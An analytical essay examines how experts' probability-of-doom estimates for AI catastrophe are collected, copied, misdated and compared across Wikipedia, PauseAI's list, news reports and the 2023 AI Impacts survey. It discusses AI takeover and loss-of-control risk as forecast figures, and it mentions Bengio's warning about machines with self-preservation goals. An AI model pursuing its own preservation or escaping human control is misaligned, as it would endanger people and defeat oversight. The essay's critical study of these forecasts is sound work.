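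The other reference is the essay itself, which a footnote summarizes. The summary is much better than the headline, but it wrongly describes one of the 20% figures as the chance of human extinction. Christiano's figure was for the death of most humans, which would include a disaster that left three billion survivors.

Other lists picked different numbers from Christiano. Grey and Segerie used 46%. An older version of PauseAI's page listed him between Lina Khan and Dario Amodei, with a note that the cumulative risk rises to 50% once human-level AI arrives. Thomas's copy shows that the main figure at the time was 10–20%. The newer page omits the note and lists Christiano next to Leike, well above the row for AI safety researchers. He moved above Amodei, Bengio and several others because an editor chose a different one of his answers.

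Journalists have since treated Christiano's newer remarks in much the same way. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit on 9 September 2026 and wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that there was now a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Axios also quotes him as saying that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" as a result. This warning is conditional and is again about most people, but the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) presents it as support for a warning about extinction.

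In November Christiano gave a public lecture in Toronto, and three news outlets reported three different risks.

- Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, led with his remark that an AI accident was the likeliest cause of death for most people in the room.
- Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, put the chance of a takeover in the headline.
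- Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quoted two more estimates.

Wilkins' first estimate was "something like a coin flip" for a takeover if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. The second was "maybe 20 percent" that within a year, problems with misaligned AI would leave members of the audience dead, enslaved, or unable to go about life normally because of collateral damage.

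Wilkins opened the article by saying that a coin toss may be the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so". This combines the probability from the first estimate with the deadline from the second, and drops the condition about building AI as fast as possible. The headline also leaves out the collateral damage.

The 10% and the 20% are compatible, because normal life could stop without a takeover. But an editor updating Christiano's row could now cite a news report for 10%, 20% or 50%. The 50% would be the most misleading, because it would look as if he had repeated his 2023 figure, when in fact he was answering a different question.

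### Why use informal sources at all

Accepting only essays and written answers would cut Wikipedia's table from 39 rows to four and remove most of the people readers want to look up. The heads of AI companies seldom write essays about their p(doom), and if any of them answered a survey such as the ESPAI, the published results wouldn't show what they said. For someone like Altman or Hassabis, an aside in an interview may be the best evidence available, and it at least shows that he takes the risk seriously.

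Informal remarks are also public and attributed to a named person, so anyone who doubts that Pichai said 10% can check the transcript. Nobody can go back to an anonymous survey respondent and ask what "5%" meant. Interviews also preserve people's reasons, and Pichai's argument that the danger would bring people together is more useful to a reader than a percentage alone.

Wikipedia's table has improved because people can check its figures against the sources. Since June 2025 its editors have corrected Bengio's figure and replaced Altman's. They have also added Hinton's all-things-considered estimate of 10–20% to his row, which previously gave only ">50%", and explained that the higher figure is his independent impression. The references to Karnofsky's post and Christiano's essay have access dates of 6 and 7 October 2026, so someone apparently went back to the originals that week. These corrections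 don't change the copies that other people made earlier.

An editor can also avoid the conversion by printing what people said. ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders*, a page from another campaign group, gives dated quotations with links to their sources. It quotes Amodei from October 2023, when he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%, and from September 2025, when he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Wikipedia's row for him gives the 2023 range with the 2025 date and reference.

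ControlAI's page prints quotations, so a reader can see that Amodei answered twice, in different words, and can judge whether "really, really badly" means extinction. However, quotations take longer to read than percentages and can't be sorted from highest to lowest, and ControlAI, a campaign group, still chooses which ones to print.

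## Old, revised and withdrawn figures

Amodei's two answers are on record because people asked him twice. Nobody systematically asks everyone on a curated list again. A figure stays in the table until the person makes a new public remark and an editor notices it and updates the row, so someone who changes their mind privately keeps the old figure indefinitely. Journalists are also more likely to report a large change than a researcher's p(doom) staying at 10%.

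### How old the figures are

Thirty of the 39 rows in Wikipedia's table of 5 December 2026 had a date. Going by those dates, the median age of a figure was 21 months and the mean was 23. The newest, Scott Aaronson's, was less than six weeks old, and the oldest, Holden Karnofsky's, was from August 2022.

At least five of the dates are wrong, and each error makes a figure look newer than it is. The rows for Marc Andreessen, Shane Legg and Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann give the date an editor looked up the source instead of the date it was published. The difference is two days for Mann, three months for Andreessen and 14 years for Legg. The rows for Grady Booch and Dan Hendrycks have the day and month swapped, which makes each figure look about five months newer.

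| Age on 5 December 2026 | Rows, by the table's dates | Rows, by the sources' dates |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 5 | 5 |
| 1 to 2 years | 11 | 10 |
| 2 to 3 years | 9 | 7 |
| Over 3 years | 5 | 8 |

Correcting the dates raises the median age to 23 months and the mean to 29 months. Legg's row accounts for nearly all of the rise in the mean.

The nine rows without dates are probably even older. The sources for five of them (Lina Khan, Casey Newton, Kevin Roose, Emmett Shear and Eliezer Yudkowsky) are articles from July or December 2023, and those for Elon Musk and Roman Yampolskiy are from the first half of 2024. At least 22 of the 39 figures are therefore more than two years old. In July 2023 GPT-4 had been out for four months, so a figure from then can't reflect the person's view of current systems.

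### An answer from 2011

Wikipedia lists Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, at about 5–50% and dates the figure 23 May 2025, but its reference is a LessWrong question-and-answer post from May 2011, before Google bought DeepMind. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reprints part of the exchange. Asked how likely badly done AI was to lead to human extinction or suffering, Legg considered the first year or so after human-level AI and answered, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

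Legg may well still think so, but the date in the table suggests that he said it in 2025, after ChatGPT and later developments. The book's website avoids this problem by printing the year of each statement next to the person's name.

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, changed his estimate substantially in a much shorter time. His row gives a figure above 80%, but in the 2023 statement quoted in If Anyone Builds It, he also said it had been about 20% two years earlier. The odds he gave to doom therefore rose about sixteenfold, from 1:4 to 4:1. A list made in 2021 and never updated would put him level with Yoshua Bengio's present entry.

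The 80% is itself more than three years old. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a later strategy paper in which Hendrycks and others call loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people let AI improve itself at full speed. That suggests Hendrycks is still worried, but the claim is conditional and has no percentage, so an editor couldn't use it to update the row.

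Some figures have changed little. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, put the chance of doom at 70% in 2023, and Wikipedia lists his figure as 70–80% in April 2025. The developer 15 posted in September 2026 that their figure of under 1% hadn't changed much. Readers can tell this only because both people spoke about the subject again.

### What Bengio has said since 2023

Bengio's 20% dates from July 2023. He has talked about the danger many times since, apparently without giving a new percentage, and his remarks don't consistently suggest a higher or lower one.

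- In October 2025 he warned that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could bring humanity closer to extinction, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*.
- In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin", because his latest research pointed to a technical solution.
- In April 2026 he argued in an interview with the podcast host Wiblin that the leading companies were on a dangerously shaky path, and put forward his own approach, "Scientist AI", as an alternative.
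- In September 2026 he said that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026).
- In November 2026 he was still sounding the alarm in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

These remarks are consistent, because Bengio could have become more confident that a safe design would work and less confident that companies would use it. Whether his p(doom) is now above or below 20% depends on which change is larger.

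His figure could easily rise or fall if the guesses behind it changed. They multiply to 20% if human-level AI and a successful attack each have even odds, and the chance that AI or people would turn the technology against humanity is about 80% (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2). If he now puts the chance of human-level AI at 90% and leaves the rest alone, the result is 36%. If he also thinks that his research halves the chance that an attack succeeds, it falls to 18%. These new inputs are invented, but they show that he could still say 20% after greatly changing two of his guesses.

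Old remarks by Bengio have also reappeared as news. The Fortune article about his October 2025 warning later carried the date 12 May 2026. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* then began by saying that he had "renewed" his warning, though it later explained that Fortune was republishing an interview from the previous October. Anyone using the date at the top of the Fortune page would place the remark seven months late, and after his January interview about feeling more optimistic.

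### Hinton's several figures

Geoffrey Hinton has given so many figures that lists disagree about him even when they quote him correctly. His row on Wikipedia comes from a question-and-answer session in June 2024 with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. His independent impression, based on his own reasoning, was above 50%. His all-things-considered estimate, which allows for other well-informed people being less worried, was 10–20%. The two figures are consistent because only the second takes other people's views into account.

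*If Anyone Builds It* cites Hinton only for his figure above 50%. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives his figure as 10–20% for extinction within three decades. Both attributions are fair, but a reader who saw the two pages a year apart would probably conclude that Hinton had changed his mind.

The Guardian article that Amadori and colleagues cite reported Hinton's 10–20% figure and said in its headline that he had shortened the odds. He had given 10% before. But the METR session shows that a figure well above 20% can coexist with the 10–20%, so a new number alone doesn't show whether Hinton changed his opinion, answered a different question, or weighed other people's views differently.

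### Four copies of PauseAI's page

Saved copies of PauseAI's list show how a curated list changes over time. The first two are undated but, judging by their contents, are from around the winter of 2023–24 and the spring of 2024.

| Copy | Rows | People | Additions since the previous copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 19 | 16 | |
| Spring 2024 | 22 | 19 | Yampolskiy, Kokotajlo, Joep Meindertsma |
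| November 2024 | 23 | 19 | Superforecasters (as a group) |
| May 2026 | 31 | 22 | Emad Mostaque, Reid Hoffman, Nate Silver, five comparisons with other dangers |

The rows are sorted by size, so the copies also show whose figures moved. Of the 16 people in the first copy, only Musk, Hinton and Paul Christiano clearly changed places relative to the others. The other 13 were in the same order in May 2026 as more than two years earlier, except that Karnofsky and Jan Leike, who were next to each other, had swapped. Some of the 13 may have had small updates that didn't change their rank. Still, AI changed enormously in that time, and it would be surprising if so few of these people had changed their minds.

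The notes in brackets changed more than the order did. In the oldest PauseAI copy, Hinton's figure was the chance of extinction in the next 30 years if AI was unregulated. In the spring 2024 copy, the period was 20 years and the condition about regulation was gone. By November 2024 his entry had moved above the row for AI safety researchers, with a note that he had recently said "Kinda 50-50" about good outcomes for humanity and had earlier mentioned 10%. Even odds of a good outcome don't imply a 50% chance of extinction, because humanity could survive in a bad state. The oldest copy also had a note that Vitalik Buterin's figure was specifically for AI takeover, which the later copies leave out.

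Job titles give a rough idea of which rows people have checked. Between the spring and November of 2024, somebody changed Leike and Kokotajlo from current to former OpenAI employees. But PauseAI's May 2026 copy still listed Khan as "head of FTC", a job she had left in January 2025, and Yann LeCun as working at Meta, although Wikipedia's table calls him its former chief AI scientist. An out-of-date title doesn't make the percentage wrong, but it suggests that nobody had looked closely at the row for a year or more, and a person's opinion is much harder to track than their employer.

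### Figures their owners no longer want

Nobody on either list seems to have formally retracted a p(doom). This is unsurprising, since a figure given in conversation isn't a published result, and people can give a different one next time. Some have come to oppose giving such figures at all.

The clearest case is Yudkowsky, whom Wikipedia lists at above 95%, without a date, based on a 2023 article. He has since complained about the habit of trading p(doom) figures and suggested that people instead ask each other what is the least that governments would have to do to prevent extinction. His doubts predate the term. In a 2008 essay, he argued that numbers should come from numbers and advised against using a non-numerical process to produce something that looks like a numerical probability.

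The website of his book with Soares gives another reason. A single probability doesn't show whether someone thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe or can but won't. The site argues that the figures could become a self-fulfilling prophecy if most people with a high p(doom) mean that the world won't prevent it and everyone else hears that it can't. The same page still collects other people's figures, on the grounds that even rough ones show experts reporting an emergency.

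The page also has the nearest thing to a retraction, although the figure wasn't Yudkowsky's own. Hinton had said in a video that Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident. The site corrects this and calls that much confidence "insane". Wikipedia's ">95%" includes 99.999%, so a reader of the table couldn't know that Yudkowsky rejects that figure. The table lists Yampolskiy just above him, at 99.999999%.

One reasonable reply to Yudkowsky on LessWrong was that anyone with firm opinions about AI takeover should be willing to give an overall probability of it. Without one, listeners have to guess how worried the person is, and they will often guess wrong. But Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has said he dislikes being asked for his p(doom).

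Neither list has a way to mark a figure that its owner no longer offers, so people who have stopped giving figures look the same as people who haven't been asked lately. Nanda has no row on either list because he never gave a number that an editor used. Yudkowsky did give one, so his row remains, though an editor could add a note about his later objections or put the figure in the past tense.

### Old figures in new papers

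Research papers can make old figures look current. Grey and Segerie's textbook chapter is dated 23 September 2025, and its appendix lists 12 people's figures. Grey and Segerie warn that many experts don't specify the period their forecasts cover, but they don't say when the experts gave their figures. Bengio's 20% was more than two years old by the chapter's date. The appendix gives 10% for Buterin, although he had said 12% six weeks before that date.

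None of this does much harm in a chapter that uses the figures to show how widely experts disagree. It matters more for Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, which rely on PauseAI's figures. Their article came out in a journal in 2026, and a reader may assume that the inputs are about as recent. Time passes between the original remark, its appearance on a list and its use in a paper, and readers usually see only the paper's date.

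Deadlines can also change when figures are copied. Hubinger's figure of over 10% was for "the next decade", which in September 2026 meant by 2036. Shendruk quotes him correctly, but a few sentences later describes this as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030, so moving the deadline would more than double the risk for those years. A figure for "the next decade" should be listed with the date it was given, because otherwise readers can't tell when the decade ends.

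### Surveys get old too

Readers can mistake an old survey for a recent one. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. The median respondent thought there was an even chance of machines that could do most human jobs by 2040. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance that the long-run result would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The survey appeared in a book in 2016 and on the preprint server arXiv in August 2025. A reader who went by the arXiv date would think these opinions were from 2025, though they predate modern chatbots.

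The responses to one of its questions show how dated the survey is. Asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, 48% of respondents chose cognitive science and 40% chose artificial neural networks, the technology behind every leading AI system today. Nearly 18% answered that no method would ever contribute.

The 2023 ESPAI had a similar but shorter delay. The researchers collected the answers in October 2023 and released a preprint the following January, and the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR) published the paper in 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* then called it "the JAIR survey" and presented it alongside Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, as if the two were about the same age.

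Forecasts about AI can become outdated within two years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, little more than a year later. Grey and Segerie point out that respondents in 2022 also expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months.

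Opinions about doom changed much less than forecasts of AI's abilities. PauseAI's row for machine learning researchers gave a median of 5% from the 2022 survey, and a later version gave 5–10% from the 2023 survey, depending on the wording of the question. An old p(doom) need not be badly out of date just because forecasts of AI's abilities are, and the only way to find out whether it is would be to ask again.

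Researchers can repeat a survey question with a similar group later and compare the answers. Müller and Bostrom chose some of their wording to allow comparisons with earlier polls. They also describe a 1972 poll in which 67 British and American computer scientists were asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. That result is still useful as a record of what those people thought, as long as it is cited with its date.

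New survey rounds can take a long time to reach readers. In July 2025, AlexChalk was still looking for a survey more recent than the 2023 ESPAI (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), although AI Impacts had run another round in 2024. Panels that question the same people repeatedly have a shorter delay. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups in one such panel raised their expectations of AI's impact in only nine months.

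## Different questions recorded under one name

Even recent figures from good sources can be hard to compare, because people may have answered different questions. On its own, a p(doom) figure doesn't specify which outcome counts as doom, the period in which it would have to happen, or the condition, such as whether anyone builds superintelligent AI or whether governments step in. Only four of Wikipedia's 39 rows give a period for doom, all in footnotes.

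The table below gives the outcome, period and condition for five of those rows, based on the footnotes and the cited sources. The outcome for Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, comes from his Time essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026).

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | >10% | Human extinction | Next decade | None given |
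| Geoffrey Irving | 50% | Everyone dies | None given | Somebody creates superintelligence |
| Scott Aaronson | 5–50% | People doom themselves and AI plays a "causal role" | None given | None given |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9–99.999999% | AI wipes us out | Next 100 years | None given |
| Dario Amodei | 25% (listed as 10–25%) | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | None given |

No two of the five answered the same question.

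### The outcome

Axios cited Amodei, who gave a figure of 25%, as an influential person who shared Hubinger's view. Amodei's figure is higher than Hubinger's, but he may be less worried about extinction. His 25% is the chance that things go really, really badly, which could happen in many ways that leave most people alive. His figure for extinction could therefore be anything from 0% to 25%.

Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a set of interactive charts about possible AI futures, uses a different marker for each kind of outcome. By Globaia's count, the people it plots were answering at least four different questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly. Extinction is the narrowest of these outcomes, so a consistent person should give it a lower figure than "ending or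 subjugating humanity" or "things going very badly", which both include it.

Even one person's figures for different outcomes can differ widely. An economist who appeared on Doom Debates gave 0.1% as the chance of total extinction. When Shapira brought this up in a later episode, the economist said that the figure for the collapse of civilization would have been "one percent or something". A list could have recorded either number as the economist's p(doom), just as editors have picked different figures from the several Christiano gave.

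A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* invented a conversation to show how this ambiguity misleads people. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that humanity will very likely lose its power over the future, though people may survive. Bob thinks so too, but he takes "doom" to mean that AI kills everyone, so he says 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob sees little danger of losing power, when he considers it 95% likely and accepts it for the sake of progress. They agree about what will happen and disagree about whether it would be bad, but someone comparing their numbers would conclude the opposite.

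Aaronson's definition is broad in another way, because AI only has to be one of the causes. A nuclear war that began when generals trusted a faulty AI warning system might count as doom under his definition, but it wouldn't count as an AI takeover. Some people go further and include dangers unrelated to AI. King pointed out in a reply to a reader that someone whose p(doom) is high because of bioterrorism could be mistaken for someone who fears AI.

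The mathematician Timothy Gowers deals with this at the start of a blog post, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), by saying that he will use "x-risk" only for extinction by AI. One of his calculations depends on that definition. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the risk by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. If doom meant a takeover that most people survived, the same reduction would save far fewer lives.

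### The period

The table lists Hubinger, Toby Ord and Lex Fridman at around 10%. Hubinger's figure is for the next decade. Ord is a philosopher who writes about threats to humanity, and the article that Wikipedia cites for his figure is about the risk this century. Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills us, according to a footnote in King's essay. Hubinger is probably by far the most worried of the three, although the table doesn't make this obvious.

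One way to put such figures on the same scale is to assume that the risk stays constant. If the risk is 10% in every decade, humanity has a 90% chance of getting through each one. Seventy-five years is 7.5 decades, so the chance of extinction over that time is

1 − 0.9^7.5 ≈ 0.55

or about 55%. (Simply multiplying 10% by 7.5 gives 75%, which is too high, because humanity can only go extinct once.) In the other direction, Ord's 10% over a century comes to about 1% per decade, a tenth of Hubinger's minimum.

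Globaia makes the same assumption, year by year, to compare forecasts with safety limits for other technologies. For an existing dam, the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per year. A risk of 10% per decade is about 1 in 95 per year, roughly a hundred times higher. An average rate is good enough for this rough comparison. A forecast without a deadline can't be converted to a yearly rate, so Globaia had to leave out AI Impacts' latest survey result.

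A constant rate suits dangers such as floods, where one year is much like the next, but it is a poor assumption for working out the total risk from AI over a lifetime. Hubinger doesn't think the risk from AI is constant. The radio station Gaydio quotes him as saying that "the risk from present models is low" and that he worries about superintelligence, which could arise if AI builds a smarter version of itself. Irving believes that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. If they are right, most of the danger comes around when AI overtakes people, and the risk should be much lower afterwards if humanity survives.

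Suppose the risk is 10% in the first decade and 1% in each later one, because people have either made superintelligence safe or agreed not to build it. The total over 75 years is 16%. Now suppose superintelligence takes longer to arrive, so that the risk is 10% in the first decade, 40% in each of the next two and 1% per decade after that. The total is 69%. Hubinger's figure for the next ten years is compatible with both, so we can't tell from it which is closer to what he believes.

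A constant rate is also misleading when people are uncertain how dangerous AI is. Axios explains that inside an AI lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A researcher might think there is a 20% chance that advanced AI carries a 50% risk of extinction per decade, and an 80% chance that it is harmless. That researcher's figure would be 10% for the next decade (0.2 × 0.5) but only about 20% for 75 years, and it would never exceed 20% over any longer period. Each decade that people survived would be evidence that AI was harmless, and a constant rate doesn't account for that evidence.

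### The condition

According to a footnote in his row, Irving's 50% applies if somebody creates superintelligence. In his Time essay, published 12 days before the X post that Wikipedia cites, he puts the chance that "we all die because of the development of smarter-than-human AI systems" at about 50%, without that condition. The two statements mean nearly the same thing for someone who is almost sure that superintelligence is coming. But Irving also calls for a pause in AI development, so he presumably thinks there is some chance that people will hold off.

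The law of total probability connects the two kinds of figure. If S stands for somebody building superintelligent AI and T is a deadline, then

P(doom by T) = P(S by T) × P(doom by T | S by T) + P(no S by T) × P(doom by T | no S by T)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The last term covers the remaining ways that doom could happen, such as terrorists using weaker AI to design a virus.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2036, a 50% chance of doom if it arrives by then, and a 1% chance of doom if it doesn't. Their overall risk estimate is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.108, or about 11%. They could give Irving's conditional figure of 50% and also agree with Hubinger's "over 10%". A reader who compared only the percentages would think Irving was about five times as worried as Hubinger. If the chance of superintelligence were 90% instead, the overall risk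 would be about 45%, which is also over 10%.

This example assumes that a catastrophe would quickly follow superintelligence. If superintelligence arrived in 2035, only a year or so would remain before the deadline, so a conditional figure with no time limit, such as Irving's, would be too high to use in the formula.

People who give the same overall figure can also disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be. Two people might both say 10% for the next decade, again assuming a 1% risk from other causes. If one is 90% sure that superintelligence will arrive in that time, that person must think it carries an 11% risk. If the other gives it a 20% chance of arriving, that person must think the risk is 46%. They would probably react very differently to news that a company was about to finish building it.

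A very high overall figure requires near-certainty about every step. If Yampolskiy's 99.9% (99.99% according to Axios) has no unstated condition, he must be almost certain that people will build dangerous AI within a century, that nobody will stop them, and that the AI will then wipe everyone out. If he meant the risk once superintelligence exists, he would only need to be almost certain of the last step.

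People also often don't say whether their figures assume that governments will intervene. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who helped set up the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), is listed at 75% with no footnote. In an interview with Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he called extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. It isn't clear whether the 75% depends on the same condition. Developer 15, by contrast, gives a figure under 1% because they expect humanity will always find ways to intervene.

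These two figures could almost come from the same view of the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 75% if nobody intervenes and 0.1% if governments do, and that intervention is 99% likely. The overall risk is then 0.01 × 0.75 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.8%. Someone with this view would say 75% if they left out the chance of intervention and "under 1%" if they included it. Krueger and 15 may well disagree about the danger too, but we can't tell from their rows.

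Some people spell the condition out. The post *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives its writer's figure as around 80%. Most of the other 20% is the chance that the US government will stop anyone from creating superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, and the rest is the chance that the writer is wrong about everything. So the writer thinks that superintelligence built without such a delay would almost certainly kill everyone, a probability well above 80%.

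Eliezer Yudkowsky's main complaint about p(doom) is similar. In a thread reprinted in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he writes that people should want "action-conditional doom", the risk given what people decide to do. The post suggests at least separating the risk of building superintelligence soon with present techniques from the overall risk. One commenter objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first figure could be far too high, and others would then quote it as a forecast.

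Yudkowsky prefers to ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction, but that question also needs to be made more precise, even though its answer isn't a number. Commenters asked whose policy he meant, and whether "prevent" meant cutting the risk to 10%, 1% or zero.

### Whether to drop the term

King thinks people who want to reduce the risk should stop using the term "p(doom)". His first reason is that it causes people to argue about different things without noticing. One person may doubt that large language models can lead to human-level AI, another that human-level AI would quickly become superintelligent, and a third that superintelligence would be hard to align. All three could give a low p(doom), and evidence that changed one person's mind might be irrelevant to the others.

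He also thinks the term is bad for persuasion. Most people find both explicit probabilities and the idea of extinction by AI strange, so hearing them together makes it easy to reject both. He argues that campaigners warned the world about climate change and nuclear war without centring the discussion on probabilities. A high p(doom) has also come to signal membership in one group, so outsiders can dismiss everyone in it as "doomers" as soon as one member makes a bad argument. He recommends describing the exact outcome to people who are comfortable with probability and using ordinary language with everyone else.

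King labels the essay "complete speculation", informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter. Examples are nearly enough to support his point about ambiguity, and there are plenty. His claims about persuasion would need evidence, and the events of September 2026 count somewhat against them, since Hubinger put a probability on human extinction and a huge audience paid attention. But Hubinger also stated the outcome and the period, as King advises, and said plainly that AI could kill all humans, so nobody can tell how much the number added.

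*In partial defence of p(doom)* accepts that people mean different things by the term and that the term isn't worth spreading, but defends the number as a quick way to find out where someone stands. If an employee of an AI company says less than 1%, the writer assumes they probably don't know the arguments and explains the situation to them. If the employee says 80%, the conversation can go straight to what someone in their job should do. In either case, the natural next question is "why?", and the number has served its purpose once the person starts to explain.

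The defence holds when the gap between two people is bigger than a change of question could produce. If LeCun's "<0.01%" and Yampolskiy's 99.9% were both about this century, no plausible choice of outcome, period or condition would reconcile them. Ordering people in the middle of the range is much less reliable. About half of the figures in Wikipedia's table fall between 5% and 50%. The economist's answer changed tenfold with the outcome, and the made-up example above rose from 11% to 50% when the condition was added. A list sorted by size, such as PauseAI's, therefore ranks these people partly by which question each of them had in mind.

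### What a survey settles

Survey designers also have to choose an outcome, a period and a condition, and they can choose badly. For example, ESPAI combined extinction with severe disempowerment in one question, so nobody can tell from the answers what respondents thought about extinction alone. Respondents may also disagree about what counts as severe. But everyone given a question answers the same one, and anyone who doubts the result can read the wording. AI Impacts also randomly assigned different wordings to respondents, so researchers can measure how much the wording changes the answers.

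## Surveys of published AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers about very bad outcomes four times, but the 2023 round still seems to be the latest with published results. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, ran another in 2024. She told AlexChalk in July 2025 that the results should be out soon, and wrote in AI Impacts' FAQ that October that they were "coming soon!"

Grace makes a good case for surveying researchers. In *Katja Grace*, a short TIME profile, she says that people who look only at "the loudest five AI researchers on Twitter" get quite a different picture of what the field thinks. The curated lists have much the same problem, though they include a few more people. Whether ESPAI gives a more accurate picture depends on who replied and how they understood the questions.

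### How the 2023 survey worked

The six venues in 2023 were five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. Earlier rounds covered only NeurIPS and ICML. Adding the other venues brought in more specialties but hardly changed the results. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the original two conferences, who made up 58% of respondents, held views very similar to those of the whole group.

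In early October 2023 the team emailed everyone to announce the survey. To test whether payment would increase replies, they offered $50, or the same amount for charity, to 5% of the addresses and invited another 5% without payment. The group offered payment replied much more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including those first offered nothing. Most researchers got their invitation on 15 October and up to four reminders over the next eight days, and the survey closed on the 24th. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.

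| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Names collected from publications | about 21,800 |
| Email addresses found | 20,066 |
| Working addresses | 18,459 |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 |
| Finished | 2,650 |

The team gave each person a random selection of the questions so that the survey could cover many topics while taking each person about 15 minutes. They also wrote several versions of some questions and assigned them at random.

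### Three versions of the extinction question

Near the end of the survey reported by Grace and colleagues, each respondent gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half got a basic version of the question, in which the cause was "future AI advances". A quarter got a version about losing control of AI, and a quarter got the basic version with a deadline.

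| Cause in the question | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean | Said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Two of the means, 16.2% and 14.4%, are often confused. Both are correct, but they come from different questions, so an article that cites one doesn't contradict an article that cites the other. The paper also has a small error in its text, which describes the last column as the share of respondents who gave more than 10%. A chart describes it as the share who gave 10% or higher, which must be right, because if 51% had answered above 10% on the control question, its median would also be above 10%.

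People asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median twice as high as those asked the basic question. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways that AI advances could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, and with groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap that big less than 1% of the time. A likely explanation is that mentioning control brings to mind a particular story, which can feel more probable than the general category it belongs to.

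The deadline lowered the mean by only 1.8 points, which could be chance, and did not change the median. Perhaps most respondents think nearly all the danger falls within a century, or perhaps they didn't pay much attention to the deadline.

Nearly all respondents (2,704) also answered a more general question. They were asked to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Logically, the mean should have been at least as high as in the extinction questions, because respondents were told to assume powerful AI and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment. The format probably explains the difference, since people who divide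 100% among five outcomes have less left for the worst one than people who estimate its probability alone.

The form of the question affects the mean much more than the median. The median has also been stable over time. On the general question it was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023. The two extinction questions that AI Impacts used in both of those years had medians of 5% and 10% each time.

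### What a median of 5% means

The news site Decrypt reported the result as if 5% of researchers were worried, which confuses a probability with a share of people. If 100 researchers all put the risk at 5%, the median is 5% and all of them see a real danger. If five of them put it at 50% and the other 95 put it at zero, 5% are worried and the median is zero.

The share of respondents who count as worried depends on the threshold chosen. On the general question, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, 38% gave at least 10%, and about one in ten gave at least 25%. Any of these figures would be fair to use in a headline that also states the threshold.

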